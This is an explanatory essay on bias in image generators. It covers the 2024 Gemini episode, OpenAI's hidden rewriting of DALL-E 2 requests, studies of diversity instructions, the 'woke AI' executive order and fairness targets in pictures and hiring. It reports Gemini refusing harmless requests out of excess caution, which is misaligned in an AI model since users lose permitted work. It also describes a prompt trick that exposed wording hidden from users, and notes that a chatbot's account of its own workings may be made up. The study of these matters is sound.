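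There is better evidence that generated images could affect the gender balance of later models' training data than that they have. Bianchi and colleagues reported in 2022 that people were already generating millions of images a day, often with full rights to publish and sell them. In their study of occupations, Girrbach and colleagues write that developers increasingly use synthetic images deliberately to train other models. Neither paper measures how many generated images are in a training collection or how they affect its gender balance.

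The bias in the original LAION pictures must have come almost entirely from people's photographs and captions, because LAION-400M dates from 2021, before the release of Stable Diffusion. Gupta and Brown found no steady worsening since then, as men's share rose in SDXL but fell in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. This is only weak evidence against a feedback loop, because the versions also differ in design and in how their developers selected the data. A loop wouldn't necessarily favor men. Pictures from a system like DALL-E 3, which drew women as 73% of its pilots, would push the next collection toward women.

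## The Gemini image generation episode

Developers have known since at least 2022 that image generators produce skewed pictures, and some have tried to correct this. In February 2024, one such correction led Google's Gemini chatbot to produce pictures of Black and Asian Founding Fathers and dark-skinned German soldiers from 1943. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people three weeks after launching its image generation feature.

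### From launch to return

Google added image generation to its chatbot, then called Bard, on February 1, 2024 (Google, *Gemini Pro in Bard now available in MENA along other features*, 2024). The images came from a model called Imagen 2. A week later Google renamed the chatbot Gemini (SiliconANGLE, *Google CEO Sundar Pichai calls inaccurate Gemini responses ‘unacceptable,’ promises fix*, 2024). Google's launch announcement, *Bard’s latest updates*, mentions filters against pictures of named people, which may be why the requests that caused trouble were for "a pope" or "a Viking" rather than for George Washington.

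9to5Google traces the controversy to a post on X that showed Gemini's pictures of Australian, American, British and German women, all with darker skin. Jack Krawczyk, who worked on Gemini, replied that this was not incorrect. He was right about each picture, since there are dark-skinned women in all four countries, but as a group the pictures didn't represent most of the women in those countries.

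Other users requested images of historical figures. One asked for a portrait of a Founding Father and got four men in colonial dress: a Native American in a headdress, a Black man, an Asian man and another man with dark skin. The Washington Post's *Google takes down Gemini AI image generator* (2024) describes these pictures and others showing a Black woman as a Viking and an Indian woman as pope. The images of the soldiers came from a request for a German soldier of 1943, which Ars Technica's *Google’s hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) reproduces.

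Some of these pictures were less accurate than others. The Catholic Church bars women from becoming pope, but the Post pointed out that several contenders to succeed Pope Francis were Black cardinals from Africa, so a Black man is a fair answer to a request for "a pope". Pictures of nonwhite Founding Fathers can't be defended this way, because the Founding Fathers were all white.

Gemini also refused some requests. MPR News' *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results 'offended our users'* (2024) reports that it often thwarted requests for white people, and the newsletter Stratechery found that it seemed to refuse every request for white men. But when a Washington Post reporter asked for an engineer, a teacher, a handsome man and a few others, Gemini drew white people. Both faults certainly occurred, but nobody outside Google has counted how often. Most of the evidence is pictures that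 annoyed users chose to post, which can't establish a rate.

Google admitted on Wednesday, February 21, that Gemini was "missing the mark", and on Thursday it stopped Gemini from generating any images of people (Axios, *Google pauses AI image generation after diversity controversies*, 2024). Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, published an explanation on Friday. The following Tuesday, the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that some of Gemini's responses had "offended our users and shown bias", which he called unacceptable. *Google CEO calls AI tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'* (Albergotti, 2024) includes the full memo, in which Pichai promised structural changes, better launch procedures and more testing. The memo also covered text answers, since Gemini had equated Elon Musk's influence on society with Hitler's.

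Pichai pledged to relaunch the feature within weeks, but it took six months. In late August 2024, Google began letting paying customers make pictures of people again, in English at first, with a newer model called Imagen 3. Google's *New in Gemini* rules out photorealistic pictures of identifiable individuals, pictures of minors, and excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes. These limits have little to do with what went wrong in February, since a picture of an unnamed German soldier breaks none of them. The improved test sets that Google mentions in the same announcement are more relevant.

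### What happened inside Gemini

Raghavan named two faults in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, because users around the world who ask for football players probably want to see more than one ethnicity. This tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", which explains the images of the Founding Fathers. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended, and it refused harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive.

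He did not say what "tuning" meant, and WSVN's *Google says its AI image generator would sometimes overcompensate for diversity* fairly describes his account as a "partial explanation".

Ars Technica inferred that Gemini was adding a diversity instruction, wording that asks for people of varied gender or ethnicity, to each request before passing it to the image model, Imagen 2. On this account, if a user typed "make a painting of the founding fathers", the chatbot would insert a term like "South Asian" or "non-binary", and Imagen 2 would then draw, for example, a South Asian Founding Father, as instructed. The image model would have worked correctly, and the mistake would lie in the chatbot's change to the request.

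There is little direct evidence for this rewriting. Someone on X claimed to have persuaded Gemini to describe the procedure, and Ars Technica judged the description consistent with how developers normally instruct chatbots, but chatbots can make up explanations of how they work. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* presents the rewriting as fact and also attributes the refusals to it, whereas Raghavan attributed them to excessive caution. Google's explanation doesn't mention added wording.

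Margaret Mitchell, who used to co-lead Google's ethical AI team, described two possible mechanisms to the Post. One was added wording, perhaps chosen at random. The other was re-ranking, in which the system makes more pictures than it shows and puts those with darker skin first. In her example, it makes ten pictures and the user sees four.

A rough calculation suggests that added wording explains the Founding Fathers pictures better than re-ranking alone. Re-ranking can only promote pictures the image model has already made. If 5% of Imagen 2's Founding Fathers were non-white without intervention, the chance of finding at least four among ten pictures would be about one in a thousand. If instead the chatbot attached one of four ethnicities, including white, to each picture at random, the chance that all four pictures showed non-white men would be 0.75⁴, or 32%. The 5% and the four ethnicities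 are guesses, and people post only the strangest results, but the two probabilities differ enough that re-ranking alone looks unlikely.

This doesn't rule out a third possibility, that Google had trained Imagen 2 itself to vary the people it drew. Raghavan's word "tuned" fits that at least as well. Added wording is a good guess, but Google has never confirmed it in its public explanation.

### OpenAI's correction of 2022

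OpenAI had already added wording to users' requests. On July 18, 2022, it announced a technique to make DALL-E 2's pictures "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population". According to OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, the system applied the technique whenever a request described a person without giving a race or gender, such as "firefighter". Users became 12 times as likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. OpenAI gave only this ratio, so the share of users who said this could have risen from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%.

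OpenAI didn't say how the technique worked, but a user named Andy Baio found out the same day. He entered the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells" so that any words OpenAI added to the end would appear on the sign. DALL-E 2 drew people holding signs with words like "woman", "black" and "Asian". OpenAI added words to only some requests. *A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan, 2022) describes the experiment and concludes that OpenAI had changed users' requests instead of fixing the model. Nobody has published evidence this good about Gemini.

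OpenAI's published condition had the flaw that later embarrassed Google. "A portrait of a Founding Father" gives no race or gender, so it meets the condition just as "firefighter" does. Only someone who knows the history can tell that both are already fixed. Ars Technica reports that OpenAI's method produced some awkward pictures at first, which got less attention because the company was small, and that OpenAI later refined its instructions. Meta's image generator also drew racially diverse Founding Fathers, according to Brookings' *Rendering misrepresentation*.

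### A fault in the remedy

The error in Gemini's pictures of the Founding Fathers came from a remedy for skewed output, not from historical bias. The Founding Fathers were white men, and paintings show them that way, so a model that copied those paintings faithfully would have been correct.

Historical bias was part of the reason for correcting image models' output. Offert and Phan write that people call DALL-E 2's output a problem even though the model makes no statistical error. They say it portrays "with devastating accuracy" the whiteness that has long dominated Western pictures. That is close to Suresh and Guttag's definition of historical bias, but image models also exaggerate what they learn, as the previous section showed.

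An image generator needs to treat a request for an engineer differently from a request for a German soldier of 1943. Drawing only white men as engineers suggests that nobody else does the job, but a picture of a Black man in a 1943 German uniform implies that the German army was then open to people whom the Nazi state persecuted. The Verge, quoted by Ars Technica, complained that some of the pictures "were essentially erasing the history of race and gender discrimination". The remedy therefore caused a representational harm of its own, partly to the groups it was meant to help.

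### Testing diversity instructions on history

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, measured how much such an instruction reduces accuracy. They tested DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 instead of Gemini because Google had paused Gemini's generation of images of people.

They assembled 756 cases, 600 about race and 156 about gender. Each case names a historical event and a kind of participant, and lists which groups took part. OpenAI's GPT-4o proposed the events and identified the groups from Wikipedia articles. Two people checked 100 of the race cases and found the list of groups correct in 93% of them.

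The researchers asked each image model to show the faces of representative participants, then repeated the request with one of two diversity instructions. The first asked for people "from diverse racial groups". The second added a condition, roughly "if all individuals can be [a participant] irrespective of their skin color or races". Software sorted the faces in each picture into seven racial groups.

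The score is the share of the seven groups that a picture correctly includes or leaves out, based on whether the group took part. A picture of the Founding Fathers with white, Black and East Asian men correctly includes white men and leaves out four other groups, so it scores 5/7, or 71%. The table gives DALL-E 3's average scores on race.

| Request | "Diverse racial groups" | "Irrespective of … races" |
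|---|---|---|
| No diversity instruction | 64.9% | 64.9% |
| Diversity instruction | 56.6% | 56.4% |
| Instruction, after a language model thinks step by step | 64.8% | 62.9% |
| Instruction, with facts a language model recalls | 66.1% | 60.9% |
| Instruction, with facts retrieved from Wikipedia | 68.6% | 69.5% |

The instructions lowered accuracy by about 8.4 points, or 0.6 of a group per picture. On average, DALL-E 3 already got two and a half of the seven groups wrong, and the instructions raised this to three.

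DALL-E 3's starting score may be so low because OpenAI rewrites requests to the model, which could have added ethnicities even where the researchers gave no diversity instruction. But Stable Diffusion 2.0, which does no such rewriting, started at a similar score of about 64% and fell to 61% and 59% with the two instructions. Mistakes by the face-sorting software probably lowered every score, so the drops are more reliable than the scores themselves.

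Retrieving historical facts first more than made up for the loss. A language model read Wikipedia passages about who took part and added the answer to the request. However, Wan and colleagues had used the same kind of Wikipedia search to make their answer key, so this method had access to something close to the key. Even then, DALL-E 3 got just over two in seven groups wrong.

In Wan and colleagues' figures on race, asking the language model to think step by step recovered nearly all of the loss with one instruction and about three-quarters with the other. They nevertheless describe the method as a failure, citing an example in which the model noted that only men took part and then planned how to change that. Axios had written in February that AI tools weren't smart enough to vary images of "a judge" but not of "a judge from the 18th century". A few months later, a language model could do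 much of this when asked to think first.

The gender results are less useful because, for one of the instructions, the paper gives DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion the same figures on all four measures, which looks like a copying mistake.

### The same instruction in different models

Wan and colleagues' cases can be checked against the historical record. For an ordinary request, the aim is usually a mixture of people, and a diversity instruction can also fail to produce that. In *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025) asked five image models for pictures of workers in five occupations, first with a neutral request and then with explicit diversity instructions. They made ten pictures each time and labeled them by hand. Some of the results for three commercial models are below, with the share under the neutral request first.

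| Model | Women among CEOs | Women among software engineers | Women among nurses | White people among CEOs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen 4 (Google) | 50% → 90% | 0% → 90% | 100% → 40% | 100% → 0% |
| DALL-E 3 (OpenAI) | 70% → 100% | 60% → 100% | 30% → 29% | 10% → 40% |
| Grok-2 (xAI) | 0% → 100% | 0% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 90% → 30% |

Grok-2 went from drawing only men as software engineers to drawing only women. Imagen 4 did almost the same, and the chief executives it drew went from all white to none white. In DALL-E 3's images, the share of chief executives who were white rose from one in ten to four in ten. The open model FLUX.1-dev drew women as chief executives less often with the instruction (33%) than without it (56%).

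With only ten pictures, a result of nine women is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 56% to almost 100%, so small differences in the table mean nothing. But a jump from none to nine or ten is far too large to be due to chance.

The overshooting probably happens because the model makes each picture separately, and a picture of one person can't be diverse. Given the same request for diversity ten times, the model may show someone who departs from the stereotype every time, producing ten women. Choosing "a man" or "a woman" at random before each picture would give a mixture, which is roughly what Mitchell described. It would still put women among the Founding Fathers unless the system first checked whether the request left gender open.

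### Gemini's default person in 2026

Google's newer image models don't show the pattern that users complained about in 2024. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) tested the versions of Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 available on January 28, 2026. He asked each model for photorealistic pictures of "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", 400 times per wording, for a total of 1,600 pictures per model.

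Software labeled 93.7% of the people in Gemini's images as women, 95.9% as white, and none as Black or Asian. GPT Image 1.5 drew 70.6% men and 96.9% white people. Its share of men varied with the prompt's wording, from 99.2% for "a human being" to 27.5% for "someone", while Gemini drew mostly women with every wording.

Balestri suggests that Gemini's lean toward women may be an over-correction for the male bias in training data. This is a guess, since he had no access to Google's training methods. The results for race count somewhat against it, because Gemini produced no Black or Asian people in 1,600 tries, which would presumably not have happened if Google were still pushing hard for variety. Balestri also used Google's service for developers, so his pictures would not show the effect of any wording the Gemini app may add to requests.

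The labels came from DeepFace, the program whose results for Stable Diffusion looked doubtful in the previous section. If it mistakes women for men, Gemini's true share of women is higher than 93.7%. The label "white" is less reliable. Balestri measured skin tone separately on a six-step medical scale, and 71% of Gemini's pictures of "a person" fell on the third and fourth steps, compared with about 6% of GPT's. Makeup and warm lighting may account for some of that, but the people in Gemini's pictures were probably more varied than the race labels suggest. They still fell far short of the range of people that Google promised users in 2024.

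### Slant, carelessness or haste

In 2024 people drew different lessons from Gemini's pictures. Musk called the errors "racist and anti-civilizational", and the New York Post put one of the pictures on its front page. In a letter, Senator Lummis's office asked whether Google would commit to putting factual accuracy ahead of "ideological viewpoints" when training its models. On this reading, Gemini worked as its makers intended, and their intentions came from their politics.

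Albergotti, a technology journalist, thought the episode "isn't really about bias". As he understood it, nobody at Google had intended to depict the pope as a woman. He thought the company had tried to reduce bias, but had made technical errors in the guardrails around a sound model and moved too fast because of competition. Google co-founder Sergey Brin said, "We definitely messed up on the image generation."

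Mitchell objected to correcting a system after training it, and wanted developers to choose better training data from the start. The Post notes that adding rules is cheaper than filtering billions of captioned pictures, and that companies usually do so after bad publicity. Offert and Phan had already objected more harshly to the correction made to DALL-E 2. They saw it as largely self-serving, a way to carry on with business while concealing racial injustice.

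The historical pictures are poor evidence of a political motive, because showing Black soldiers in Hitler's army serves no political program. The refusals are better evidence, since the reported ones were all refusals to depict white people. Raghavan wrote that Google did not want Gemini to refuse to draw any particular group. That may well be true, but outsiders can't check it without seeing the instructions and the training data. Google did make a choice about values when it decided that an open-ended request should produce a range of people. It acknowledged this policy openly, and Krawczyk promised to keep it for requests like "a person walking a dog".

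Inadequate testing is a stronger explanation. A short list of historical requests would have exposed the fault before launch, and OpenAI's correction had been public for a year and a half. Most of Pichai's promises concerned launch procedures and testing, which suggests that Google's management saw the problem there. This doesn't rule out slant, because a team worried about the model showing too many white faces might never have thought to check whether it showed too few.

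### The order on "woke AI"

The political reading of the episode became federal policy on July 23, 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" (Federal Register, 2025). The order cites a "major AI model" that changed the race or sex of the pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. It doesn't name Gemini, but the examples match. It says the model made these changes because it was "trained to prioritize DEI requirements at the cost of accuracy" (diversity, equity and inclusion). That goes further than the public evidence, which shows that Google tuned Gemini to show a range of people and failed to exempt historical images, but not that it knowingly gave up accuracy.

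The order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. According to AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025), developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs. The order allows exceptions for national security systems and leaves the details to the White House budget office. It does not apply to what companies sell to other customers.

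The order is about language models. Its first example is about pictures, but it may also involve a language model, because one would have done the rewriting if Gemini did rewrite requests. A rule that puts women among the Founding Fathers would clearly fail a test of truth-seeking. It is much less clear how the two principles apply to a request for a picture of an engineer, because people disagree about which picture would be correct.

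Officials have spent 2026 turning the order into contract terms. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, drafted a clause for AI purchases and took comments on a revised version until August 3 (Robles, 2026, *GSA’s draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms*). Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies still had objections, including to the draft's "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The agency issued its clause around the end of September, as a departure from the standard purchasing rules. Some commenters on the drafts were relieved but still worried about how it would work in practice (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). The Pentagon followed in October with a memo to its purchasing officials on carrying out the two principles (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon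 issues guidance on AI procurements*).

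## What a model's output should match

Every correction to a model's output has a target, such as a share of women, even if the developers never write it down. The plain request "a surgeon" has at least five possible targets.

| Target | Women in 100 pictures | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The training pictures | Depends on which pictures count | They may already be skewed |
| The US workforce | 22 | The user may not be American |
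| The world's workforce | Probably between 8 and 22 | Good counts cover only some regions and specialties |
| Equal shares | 50 | Hides the shortage of women |
| The user's stated wish | Whatever the user asks for | This user hasn't said |

Training pictures can provide more than one figure for a model's output to match, because women's share can be lower among pictures whose captions don't mention gender. This was true of the pictures of engineers used to train Stable Diffusion.

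The 22% comes from the 2023 labor statistics that Gupta and Brown use. *Global Collaborations Help Expand Surgical Workforce Opportunities for Women* (Sion, Chalwe and colleagues, 2025) puts the share of American surgeons who are women at about 25%, compared with 17% in England, 15% in Latin America and 6% in China. In East, Central and Southern Africa, it was one in ten in 2022, according to *The Evolution of the Specialist Surgeon Workforce*. *Women in Japanese cardiovascular surgery* reports that 1,178 of 14,651 heart surgeons worldwide, or 8%, are women. The worldwide share for all surgeons is probably higher, because women are especially rare in heart surgery.

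The choice of target can also change which model looks better. By Gupta and Brown's figures, Stable Diffusion 1.5 was on average 28.9 points away from an even split between men and women, and the newer 3 Medium was 29.1 points away, so nothing had improved. But the average shortfall of women compared with the workforce fell from 27.1 points to 20.4. Both can be true because a job like nursing is mostly female. If a model goes from drawing 45% women as nurses to 75%, it gets closer to the workforce and further from an even split. (The gender labels in that study are doubtful, but the two measures would pull apart with perfect labels too.)

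### A surgeon in 1850 and a group of surgeons

If the user asks for "a surgeon in 1850", most of these targets fail. Women were less than 2% of American surgeons fifty years ago, according to Sion and colleagues, so today's 22% would be wrong even for the 1970s, and equal shares would be further off. Matching the training pictures might work if the model was trained on enough paintings and photographs of the period, but otherwise it may show modern surgeons in old clothes. Matching the user's wish still works, because a novelist whose heroine practices surgery in disguise can ask for a picture of her without misleading anyone.

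A percentage alone doesn't determine what a picture of "a group of surgeons" should look like, because the target could apply to each picture or to the whole set. Suppose each group has five people. If the system picks each surgeon separately, with a 22% chance of a woman, 29% of the groups will be all men (0.78⁵). If it rounds to the nearest whole person instead, every group will have four men and one woman. With the 8% found among heart surgeons, rounding would make every group all male. A system could also reach 22% by drawing 22 groups of women and 78 groups of men.

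### Facts, values and open requests

In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) divide fairness tests into three kinds. Descriptive tests use questions about the world as it is, such as which groups are overrepresented in an occupation. Normative tests use questions about what ought to happen, such as whether employers should make more effort to recruit Black management analysts. The answers depend on values, which the tester should state. Correlation tests, such as asking a model to finish "The woman worked as", leave open whether the answer should reflect the world as it is or as it should be.

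The request "a surgeon" is also of this third kind. Adding "in 1850" makes it mostly descriptive, while adding "for a poster encouraging girls to study medicine" makes it mostly normative. Wang and colleagues think correlation tests are useful for finding things to investigate but too vague to have correct answers.

A review of 37 earlier fairness benchmarks for language models found that 32 treated any difference between groups as a fault. The reviewers therefore built a benchmark that includes cases where a difference matters. Its eight scenarios have 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. Four scenarios are descriptive, including American law and claims for asylum, and four are normative, including cultural appropriation and harmful assumptions. In half of the questions for each scenario, the right answer distinguishes between groups. For example, a shop that bans headwear can refuse to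 let a job applicant wear a baseball cap, but the law generally requires it to accommodate a hijab. In the other half, the right answer treats the groups alike.

The benchmark has two scores. Difference awareness is the share of the first half that the model gets right. Contextual awareness shows whether the model also singles out groups when it shouldn't:

correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + distinctions made where the groups should be treated alike)

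Suppose a model gets 600 of the first 1,000 questions right and wrongly singles out a group in 200 of the other 1,000. Its difference awareness is 0.60 and its contextual awareness is 600/(600 + 200), or 0.75.

Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9B scored at least 0.95 on two popular fairness benchmarks but rarely reached 0.75 on the new scores, where guessing gives about 0.33. More capable models had better contextual awareness but not better difference awareness.

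The researchers then gave three of the larger models four common instructions against bias, such as a request to avoid stereotypes. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case. A model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would now answer that neither sex was. The asylum questions were an exception, perhaps because the instructions made models more likely to grant a claim to one group than to deny it to both. Instructions to pay more attention to group differences raised difference awareness but also led models to draw distinctions where none belonged. Gemini's historical pictures had a similar cause, since Google applied a general preference for variety to cases that didn't allow it.

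The drop was largest on the normative questions, but those scores partly measure agreement with the researchers' values. Someone who opposes affirmative action would grade some answers differently. The wrong answers to factual questions are clearer evidence that the instructions made the models worse. The models are two years old, though, and a multiple-choice test may not predict how a model behaves when it writes a story or screens a résumé.

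### Should pictures match the facts?

The argument for matching the workforce is that pictures of a job affect what people believe about who does it, and those beliefs should be true. On this view, labor statistics are the best evidence of who does a job, so about 22% of the surgeons in a model's images should be women.

*Who Should Be Generated?* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) argues that accurate workforce figures don't show what gender mix a model's invented characters should have. The study is about written characters, but the reasoning also applies to pictures. Someone who asks for a surgeon wants an invented person, who has no true gender for the model to get wrong. The workforce figures record who got through training, hiring and promotion, so they reflect any discrimination along the way. The paper does accept the workforce as a target when the purpose is to represent it accurately,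 as in a simulation of the labor market or a historical reconstruction.

Pictures with equal numbers of men and women make surgery look more open to women than it is. That's a real drawback, but matching the statistics wouldn't inform people very well either. If each picture had a 78% chance of showing a man, a user who gets four at a time would see four men 37% of the time (0.78⁴). Someone who wants to know the share of women in surgery is better off asking for the number.

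### Equal shares of what?

The case for equal shares is also simple. The request doesn't specify a gender, and a surgeon can be a woman or a man. Without a relevant difference between them, men and women have an equal claim to appear.

Zheng and colleagues object that equal representation gives equal weight to categories instead of people. Suppose 90% of a country's people belong to religion A and 10% to religion B. If half of the characters belong to each religion, each member of B counts nine times as much as a member of A. If someone then divides B into two denominations and gives each of the three categories a third of the characters, B's total share rises from a half to two-thirds, even though nobody has changed religion.

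Their alternative is to give every resident of the place named in the request the same weight, so each group appears in proportion to its share of the population. The target is then the same for every job. For women in the United States it is 49.8%, which is almost an even split, but for race, religion and sexual orientation, population shares can differ widely from an even split.

Zheng and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, on six roles in 12 places. They told the models to specify each character's race, religion and sexual orientation, but not which to choose. On a scale from 0 (identical to the target) to 1 (no overlap), the models' average distance from the population ranged from 0.51 to 0.61. Using equal shares as the target instead of the population changed the score for a given role and place by about 0.3 on average, even though the characters stayed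 the same.

A model's output can be far from both the actual share of women in a job and an even split. When the researchers asked each model 30 times for a chief executive in the United States, between 77% and 100% of the characters were women. In reality, 33% of American chief executives are women.

Weighting residents equally requires choosing a place, which a prompt like "a surgeon" doesn't name, and the racial mix of the United States is very different from the world's. The rule also fails for 1850, when women were about half of the population but almost none of the surgeons. Zheng and colleagues limit the rule to requests about the present that don't call for a reconstruction.

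### Following the context, and asking

A third position is that the right target depends on what the picture is for. Often only the user knows this, so the system should follow what the request states or clearly implies, and offer a choice when the request is unclear. Wang and colleagues point to Google's translation of the Turkish sentence "o bir doktor". Its pronoun has no gender, so Google offers both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor".

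Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, built a tool that does something similar for images. The user can choose equal shares, American or world statistics, or a target of their own. A language model looks up the figures, gives its sources and rates its confidence, and the tool divides the pictures accordingly. If the target for 50 surgeons is 22% women, this method would request 11 women and 39 men. Each request specifies the person, so the method should avoid the overshooting that happens when every picture gets the same diversity instruction. If the language model can't find good statistics, as for "a smiling person", the tool defaults to equal shares of six skin tones.

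In tests on 36 requests, the pictures' skin tones moved toward the chosen target. Nizam and Davis don't claim that any target is correct, and they acknowledge that a user could choose a biased one.

That objection to letting users decide has a fairly good answer, because a user can already type "a male surgeon", and one person's choice affects far fewer people than a default that applies to everyone. A more serious objection is that most people won't pick a statistic before they get a picture. A system could show two men and two women without asking, but it would then be choosing equal shares for the user. Following the context is the most workable of the three positions for pictures, since it can handle both the 1850 and poster examples, but it still needs a default for open requests. Developers should at least publish the default they use.

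### When accurate facts compound an injustice

The argument for accuracy is much stronger in hiring, because the applicants are real people. A hospital and its patients have good reason to want the most skilled surgeon it can find.

Hellman argues that it can be wrong to act on accurate facts. In one of her examples, Aliyah went to a poor school because the state divided money unjustly, and she now lacks skills that employers want. An employer who rejects her for lacking those skills has judged them correctly. But the employer's reason for rejecting her is an effect of the injustice, and the rejection makes her worse off. Hellman concludes that the employer compounds the injustice and bears some responsibility for the added harm.

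Hellman treats this as a moral reason against the rejection, which other reasons can outweigh. It may matter only for applicants who fall just short of their competitors. Employers often can't be sure why someone lacks a skill. Hellman thinks they should act on the best evidence they have and give the reason less weight when the cause is less certain. Her earlier chapter, *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (Hellman, 2017), traces the idea to a 1969 case in which an American court prohibited a seniority system that kept Black workers out of better-paid jobs. A seniority system can have this effect even when the company's records of who has worked there longest are accurate.

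Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, doubts that the employer is involved in the earlier wrong, because the employer would want the same skills in a perfectly just world. He compares the employer to a company that opens a shop wherever there is unmet demand. If a robbery has left an existing shop struggling, the new one will make things worse for its owner, but the company isn't making use of the robbery and has no duty to the owner to wait. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World*, also argues that some of the appeal of Hellman's principle comes from a separate duty.

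Eidelson still thinks accurate selection can be harmful, for a different reason. When good jobs go mostly to one race or sex, employers learn to judge people by their group, and people who expect rejection have less reason to train. Choosing the best applicants then keeps the pattern going. Predictions make this worse, because talented people from a disadvantaged group tend to have less in common with people who succeeded in the past, and so look riskier.

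The two accounts would sometimes help different people. On Hellman's account, a man from Aliyah's school has the same claim as she does, but hiring him would do nothing for women in a field dominated by men. Hiring a woman who has had every advantage would help break that pattern, though she may have suffered no injustice that rejecting her would compound. Hellman replied to Eidelson that they may simply have different intuitions about the employer's responsibility. Eidelson's objection seems right about employers who know nothing of an applicant's past, but it doesn't show that accuracy is a complete defense, an idea he also rejects.

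### Identical résumés and equal rates

Two aims that people often call fair hiring can conflict. One is to treat identical résumés identically, which paired-résumé tests measure. The other, called demographic parity, is to select the same share of each group.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to a hospital that can interview 60 people. Forty of the men have long experience, but only 20 of the women do, because earlier employers passed women over. The table compares two ways of choosing.

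| Share interviewed | Everyone with long experience | 30 men and 30 women |
|---|---|---|
| All men | 40% | 30% |
| All women | 20% | 30% |
| Experienced men | 100% | 75% |
| Experienced women | 100% | 100% |
| Less experienced men | 0% | 0% |
| Less experienced women | 0% | 12.5% |

The first method would show no callback gap in a paired-résumé test, but men would still be twice as likely as women to get an interview. The second would equalize interview rates, but a woman would then have a better chance than a man with the same résumé.

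Drawing lots would meet both aims, but a better option is to check whether the hospital's surgeons really need long experience. If a test of surgical skill predicts performance as well as experience does, and women score as well on it as men, the hospital can treat identical scores identically and still interview equal shares of men and women. Hellman notes that American law forbids using sex as a factor in most decisions, which is another reason to change the criterion instead of setting a lower bar for women. If no such test exists, the hospital has to decide which aim matters more.

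### Why hiring and pictures need different rules

A rejected applicant loses a job and can compare herself with the man who got it. When an image generator draws a man instead of a woman, nobody loses a job, and the harm comes from the pattern across many pictures. Hellman's argument therefore barely applies to pictures, because generating them doesn't turn away a victim of injustice. Eidelson's concern about stereotypes does apply, because thousands of pictures of male surgeons can reinforce them.

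Rules that suit hiring can be absurd for image generation, and vice versa. Treating identical inputs identically is a sensible minimum in hiring, but an image generator that drew a man every time someone typed "a surgeon" would also meet that standard. Picking a man or a woman at random works well when a user asks for a picture without specifying gender, but it would be a reckless way to hire surgeons. If hiring had to match the current workforce, a hospital would hire 22% women regardless of who applied. Following the user's request is fine when someone wants a picture of a male surgeon, but a hospital that asks its hiring software for male surgeons is discriminating.
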